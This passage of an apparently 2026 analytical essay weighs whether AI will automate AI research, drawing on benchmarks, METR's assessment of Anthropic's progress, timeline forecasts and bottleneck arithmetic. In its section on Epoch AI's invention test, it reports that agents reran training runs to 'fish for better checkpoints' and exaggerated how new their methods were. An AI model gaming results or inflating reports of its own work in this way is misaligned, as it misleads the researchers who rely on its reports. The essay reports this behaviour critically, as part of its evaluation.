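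*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a much larger sample. Six language models received the research literature as it stood in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. The benchmark compares these with papers published in the same fields in 2026. As a group, the models drew on as varied a literature as human researchers and chose similar tasks and methods, but they rarely proposed the specific approaches that researchers went on to use.

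An AI proposal could differ from every published paper because it was better. To check this, experts rated AI proposals and 2026 papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, and those with ideas that no human paper shared were rated lowest. These ratings make that explanation less likely, but the comparison was not entirely fair, because the papers' authors had already chosen and tested their ideas, while the AI proposals were untested. The experts' predictions of success might also change once someone carries out the ideas.

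*rTaste* (2026) tested how well AI agents propose experiments and, separately, how well they choose among them. Agents read a new paper, suggested five inexpensive experiments, predicted the results and picked the most promising experiment. About three in five suggestions from the four larger models were worthwhile, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models. The agents were worse at judging their own proposals than at making them. Running several copies of a model as a research team did not measurably improve the experiments. Three language models audited the results, and they may miss some of the same errors as the agents.

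This gap limits the value of repeated attempts. In mathematics, a proof checker can pick out one correct proof from 100 attempts. When an agent writes 100 research proposals, the agent or a person has to find the good ones. If the agent chooses between pairs with 60% accuracy, it picks the better proposal only 10 percentage points more often than chance. People can choose instead, but each additional proposal adds to their work.

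### How fast Anthropic's models improve

The tests above measure parts of the research process. In November, METR instead assessed whether Anthropic's models were improving faster because AI helped to build them. METR had access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled since October 2025 and concluded that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

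AI may account for only part of the speedup METR estimates. If progress is r times as fast as before and at least half of the extra speed comes from AI, then AI alone makes progress at least 1 + (r − 1)/2 times as fast. This lower bound is 1.5 times for METR's central estimate of 2, and 1.15 and 2 times for the ends of its interval, 1.3 and 3.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed evidence, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR listed in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. METR quoted one Anthropic researcher who preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation. Two of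 the 11 quoted researchers mentioned hiring.

The amount of code written at Anthropic offers a separate line of evidence. From the company's eightfold rise in merged code per day, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. A common economic formula shows how such an argument can work. Let C be the amount of code, R the amount of other research work, and a the importance of code:

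output = C^a × R^(1−a).

If code counts for half (a = 0.5) and R stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If code counts for a third (a = 1/3), output doubles. But if agents need twice as many lines as people to do the same job, the effective increase in code is fourfold, and output is multiplied by 2 and about 1.6 instead. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before 2025, and notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

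### A jump at Mythos or a steeper slope

METR's public case relies on a chart of AECI, an index of benchmark performance related to Epoch AI's. Anthropic's Mythos models score well above earlier models on that chart. If Mythos was a single jump, it would make the average pace since October 2025 look faster even if nothing else had changed.

The table illustrates this with an earlier pace of 15 points a year. Any jump comes at the start of the first year.

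| What changed | Gain after one year | Gain after two years |
|---|---|---|
| The pace doubled | 30 points | 60 points |
| One jump of 15 points, pace unchanged | 30 points | 45 points |
| One jump of 5.5 points, pace 1.63 times as fast | 30 points | 54 points |

All three look the same if one compares only the start and end of the first year. Telling them apart requires results from models released in between, or a longer record. The difference matters because a larger model could cause a single jump, whereas one would expect a lasting rise in pace if AI were making research faster.

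Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a step at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Including Anthropic's internal models makes that account hard to maintain and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Some close observers had expected a smaller speed-up. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

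dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of forum comments, redrew METR's chart in several ways. A jump alone did not fit, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted quite well. Because researchers need time to start using a new model and turn its help into better models, dprkay also tried delaying the change in slope by ten weeks, which gave 1.69 times.

Mythos Preview's large lead over Opus 4.7 is one reason to suspect a jump. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but dprkay thinks METR may have meant only the change in slope, not a jump. Excluding Mythos does not restore the old trend. The Opus models alone improved by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the line through the Mythos models. If both trends continued, the Opus line would soon overtake the Mythos line, so Opus may have been catching up,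 perhaps by learning from Mythos's outputs.

dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old pace. That seems a reasonable reading of a chart with few points and wide error bars. Both sides agree that progress sped up, and the public scores cannot settle how much of the gain came at once.

### Benchmark horizons and internal records

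Naam argues that such indexes greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. As evidence, Naam cites extrapolated horizons that are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google, at an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure comes from the November report, and the Google figure comes from the company's description of Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam also compares both companies' figures with 26.7 hours, an estimate for the strongest models on 1 September. That estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These ratios are about four times as large as the other pair, which is fairer because it compares each company's figure with an estimate for the matching model.

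OpenAI's success rates show how a horizon can be so short. One can fit METR's curve to the rates for the two length bands by treating the bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. This calculation is rough because it uses only two points and extends the curve to much shorter tasks.

| Estimated horizon for work without help | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
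| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. But the trend depends heavily on which success rate is used. The 50% horizon grew 2.6 times in seven months, or one doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam observed that OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly after June, but that was also at 80% success, so it may not hold for the 50% horizon that METR usually reports.

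Impossible tasks can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. A research task may be impossible because the idea cannot work or because the researcher left out information the agent needs. Suppose an agent has an 80% horizon of two hours on possible tasks, and its success rate falls with task length as gradually as in October's figures. If 15% of all tasks are impossible, the agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which cuts its horizon to 15 minutes. Critics have raised this objection with Naam.

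The two kinds of horizon also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI estimates how long a person would need. If those estimates describe OpenAI's own researchers, who know the code, the same task would be counted as much shorter. Some newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's engineers, and a difference that large would reduce the 33-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold. The timing errors that ErnestScribbler examined could also widen or narrow the gap.

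Even so, some of the gap is probably real. Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, and Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) describes Epoch AI's trial of models on Epoch's own work, which also suggests that part of the gap is real. Naam is therefore right that a researcher cannot infer from a benchmark horizon how long to leave an agent alone, but the factor of 33 does not measure the gap. To measure it, OpenAI could time its researchers on a sample of their own tasks, then run the same models on those tasks and on METR's.

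## Whether research will follow coding and mathematics

Research could follow coding in a weak sense, where AI becomes worth using for most of a researcher's tasks, or in a strong sense, where AI carries out whole projects, from choosing a question to reporting the answer. AI companies are already partway to the weak version. Most of the disagreement is about how soon AI will go on to carry out whole projects.

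### The case that it will

Research may follow coding and mathematics because much of AI research is writing code and fixing failed runs, much of mathematics is finding proofs, and AI now does a lot of both. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 and that one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

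Agents also succeed at more of the tasks researchers give them. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, twice the share in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users' bills reach $23,000 a day. That spending suggests they value the help, but it doesn't show how much research the help produces.

The next step in the argument is a feedback loop with no equivalent in ordinary programming, in which AI speeds up AI research and so shortens the wait for the abilities it still lacks. Abilities that would take four more years at the 2025 pace of research would take two years if AI doubled that pace and kept it there, or 15 months if the pace started at double and then doubled again each year.

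Todd (2026) writes in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that four more years of existing trends would probably produce AI that is superhuman at many tasks whose results are hard to check. More efficient learning algorithms could produce such AI much sooner. Todd argues that the search for these algorithms is probably checkable itself, since a researcher can train a model with a new method and measure the result. If so, AI would need to be good at only this one kind of research, and the algorithms it found would remove its other weaknesses.

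The weakest step in the argument is the inference that faster AI progress will bring the missing abilities sooner. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that much of METR's evidence for a doubled pace at Anthropic comes from tasks with clear answers. That evidence does not show that judgment is improving any faster.

### Who expects it, and when

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. The date is a goal rather than a forecast, though OpenAI says it met its previous goal, a "research intern", on time.

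The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects more, and sooner. It forecasts when AI will become a superhuman researcher, which roughly means that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that all its forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of happening before 2029.

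An easier milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) put near-complete automation of AI R&D later, in about 2032. By contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in a reading of METR's Anthropic assessment that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without people, possibly less than a year away.

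| Forecast made | Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | METR | AI does 99% of AI research and development | about 2032 |
| April 2026 | AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Automated researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (goal) |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| November 2026 | Mowshowitz | Full recursive self-improvement | possibly within a year |

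METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the November forecasts the most. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In their model, the chance of such a speedup by November had been less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions.

The forecasters then estimated the date of a superhuman researcher in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste, their term for skill at choosing and designing experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by AI gives late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate of the current acceleration, the median was February 2027.

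The dates are close together partly because the methods share evidence. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. Lorica notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included.

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on today's speed-up. In August, the AI Futures Project assumed that the extra speed programmers get from AI grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were that this extra speed doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. If programmers now work u times as fast as they would without AI, the wait in months is

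5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(u − 1)).

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Basis | Wait | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Average answer in Anthropic's April staff survey | 13 months | autumn 2027 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months | spring 2028 |
| 1.04 times | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from METR's developer trial | 44 months | spring 2030 |

Uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today moves the forecast date by about two and a half years. METR found that an earlier version of the AI Futures Project's model was even more sensitive to whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. Depending on that assumption, the automated coder could arrive in 2028 or in 2049. The AI Futures Project now gives most weight to the speed-up method.

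### Work that nobody can check quickly

Sceptics doubt that research will follow coding and mathematics. AI improved greatly in those fields, where a program can often check the answer, which helps both in training and in use. A program can't check the choice of a research direction in this way. Epoch AI warned in April that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to check.

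Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join UC Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, he welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations but said that a fuller understanding needs much more work. He did not predict in these remarks that models will stay bad at such tasks.

Feedback on research choices is slow and noisy. Suppose one way of choosing projects succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. By a standard statistical calculation, a laboratory would need nearly 400 projects chosen each way to have a good chance of detecting the difference. One agent could finish them all in under a week if each were a ten-minute programming exercise, but if each took six months, the laboratory would have to either wait centuries for the agent to do them one at a time or pay for the computing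 power to run hundreds at once.

Todd replies that checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on slower tasks but take longer. This seems right, but there is still disagreement about how much harder it is to learn judgment when feedback is slow.

Even a measurable goal may not be enough. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of the kind of research that Todd expects to make the rest possible. The researchers gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on the chips used to train AI, and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a human-developed technique, from a recent paper that neither model had seen, for having a model teach itself from its previous mistakes.

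Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the paper's gains on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and at equal running times the share was 15%. Sol also seems to have achieved these gains by copying methods it had already learned.

Both agents reran nearly identical training runs, so they could benefit from lucky results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method has not improved. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. A researcher would have to check everything carefully, and that effort keeps delegation from being worthwhile.

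The comparison is demanding, because Epoch AI chose a method that had already worked. Many human researchers with the same budget might not have matched its results either. But GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 also fell short even though they had probably seen the paper in training, so having the idea was not the only obstacle. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

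### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

If training on code and proofs also improves judgment, slow feedback matters much less. Todd argues that AI does generalise in this way and lists hard-to-check tasks on which it is improving fast. One example is LMCA, a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research that compares how models and experts score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028. METR found that models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they could still be catching up.

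On a benchmark of realistic legal tasks from the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Since the first score was zero, this could be a steady improvement that only recently became visible.

Results on research taste depend on how the test defines taste. P-Zero Research tests AI models by asking them to design experiments that improve a measurable result, such as a model's performance on a task, with as little computing power as possible. Todd reports that progress on this benchmark accelerated around the start of 2026. According to an analysis cited in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), this ability has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. But the experiments are scored against a given goal, so they show good judgment about how to reach it without testing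 whether a model can choose a good goal itself.

Hall and Myers tested how well models choose research questions and design studies in political science. Their benchmark, SnyderBench, compares models' proposals with published work by a leading researcher in the field. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly did not choose better questions. In AI safety, Baig and colleagues found that models were worse than people at choosing between proposals.

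AI does better at comparing ideas when a later result shows which was right. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Companies could train models to make such predictions using past experiments, whose results are already known, reducing the wait for feedback. There is no similar record of which unexplored questions would have been worth asking.

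Even in programming, success on an automatic check also does not guarantee the qualities that people want. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study of code that AI agents wrote for a popular programming benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

None of these results isolates the effect of training on checkable tasks. Models' judgment could improve because training on code and proofs improves their general reasoning, or because companies also train them on experts' ratings. A clean test would train only one of two identical copies of a model further on checkable problems, then have experts compare the copies' research proposals without knowing which copy wrote each one.

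How fast AI's judgment will improve depends on what drives the improvement. If skill carries over from coding and mathematics, judgment will improve as they do. If judgment depends on experts' ratings, it can improve only as fast as companies can collect them. There is good evidence so far that AI is improving at many hard-to-check tasks, but weaker evidence that it is improving at choosing questions. Todd also acknowledges that research taste and conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than other skills.

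### What the slowest part of the work does to the total

Suppose AI speeds up a share f of research work by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged. If a project used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − f, and the accelerated part takes f/s. The project as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law.

| Share of work that AI speeds up (f) | Overall speed-up if s = 10 | Overall speed-up if s = 100 | Share of remaining time that is still manual (s = 10) |
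|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 96% |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 53% |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 9% |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 0% |

A sceptic can cite the second row, where AI handles 60% of the work and replacing an agent ten times as fast as a person with one a hundred times as fast raises the overall speed-up only from 2.2 to 2.5. Someone who expects rapid change can cite the bottom of the table. With s = 10, moving from 60% to 70% of the work raises the overall speed-up by about 0.5, while moving from 90% to 100% raises it by nearly 5. If automation advanced at a constant rate, progress would therefore feel slow for years and then very fast.

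Whether that happens depends on the last tasks. If choosing questions and judging results are much harder for AI than the rest, f could stay near 80% or 90% for a long time. The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When experiments take much less effort, a researcher can run many of them instead of thinking hard about which one to run, and the total gain will be larger than the formula predicts.

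A useful tool can reduce the total time only slightly. If a scientist now does in 40 hours what used to take 47, the speed-up is about 1.2 times. By the same formula, making only a sixth of the work ten times faster would have the same effect.

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. For instance, if AI makes hypotheses easier to produce but not to test, a backlog of untested ones can build up. This can happen even while science speeds up, if scientists test more hypotheses than before but the number they produce grows even more.

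Laboratory tests often have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. Tests in AI research run on computers, so AI research has a better chance of following coding quickly than most sciences do. Its scarce resource is computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of progress:

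1. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If algorithms normally provide a share a of the growth, doubling the total through algorithms alone means improving them 1 + 1/a times as fast. For shares between a half and two thirds, that is 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments does not grow faster than before, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of this number, or 4 to 9 times.
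3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping it going takes still more work. Cotra's rough final figure is 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's result but may be too high. In July, Kwa guessed that making researchers 3.5 times as productive would double overall research progress. Cotra's figure is higher partly because it also accounts for training compute and for ideas getting harder to find.

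On these assumptions, computing power is a severe bottleneck, since researchers who work ten times as fast make only twice the progress. But in Cotra's calculation, more thinking can always make up for some of the missing experiments, whereas in Amdahl's law the manual part limits the total speedup, however fast the rest becomes. Faster thinking will keep adding to progress if careful planning can replace most experiments, but the gains will level off if researchers cannot tell which ideas work without large training runs.

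Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Forecasters allow for delays they cannot identify. For example, in a quarter of simulated futures, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project assumes that at least six months pass between an automated coder and an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work, in case some steps have to happen one after another.

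### What to watch over the next year

Further records on short, checkable tasks will be weak evidence of whether research will follow coding and mathematics. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) considered how test results would change their expectations. They agreed that they would learn little from better-than-human scores on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many already expected such scores by 2027. They would learn more if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. In that case, the median expert would put the chance of a threefold acceleration at only 20.5%, and the median superforecaster at 18%.

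More informative results would come from work that is hard to check, and from how researchers spend their time.

| Evidence | Would favour research following soon | Would favour a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's invention test, with new papers | Agents match most of the published gains and report them accurately | Agents stay far below the published gains or keep inflating their results |
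| Choosing questions and proposals | Models reach experts' level on large tests | Scores stay flat while coding and mathematics improve |
| Researchers' working hours | People spend less time on choosing and checking as well as on coding | The time saved on coding goes into choosing and checking |
| Pace of progress at AI companies | It keeps rising while computing power grows at its usual rate | It falls back, or rises only when computing power grows faster |

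Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how researchers divide their time, how they use computing power, and how much they spend on it compared with staff. These figures would help estimate f directly. METR could also repeat its comparison between people using Fable 5 and people using Opus 4.6, this time on a task that has no exact score. If the newer model gave a similar advantage when experts judged the finished research, that would be much better evidence that gains carry over to research than another improvement in optimising a script.

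If no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, that would be weaker evidence than any of these, because the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it made its research systems more secure. The sceptics would have much stronger evidence if companies continued at full speed, computing power kept growing, and agents still needed people to tell them which problems were worth solving.
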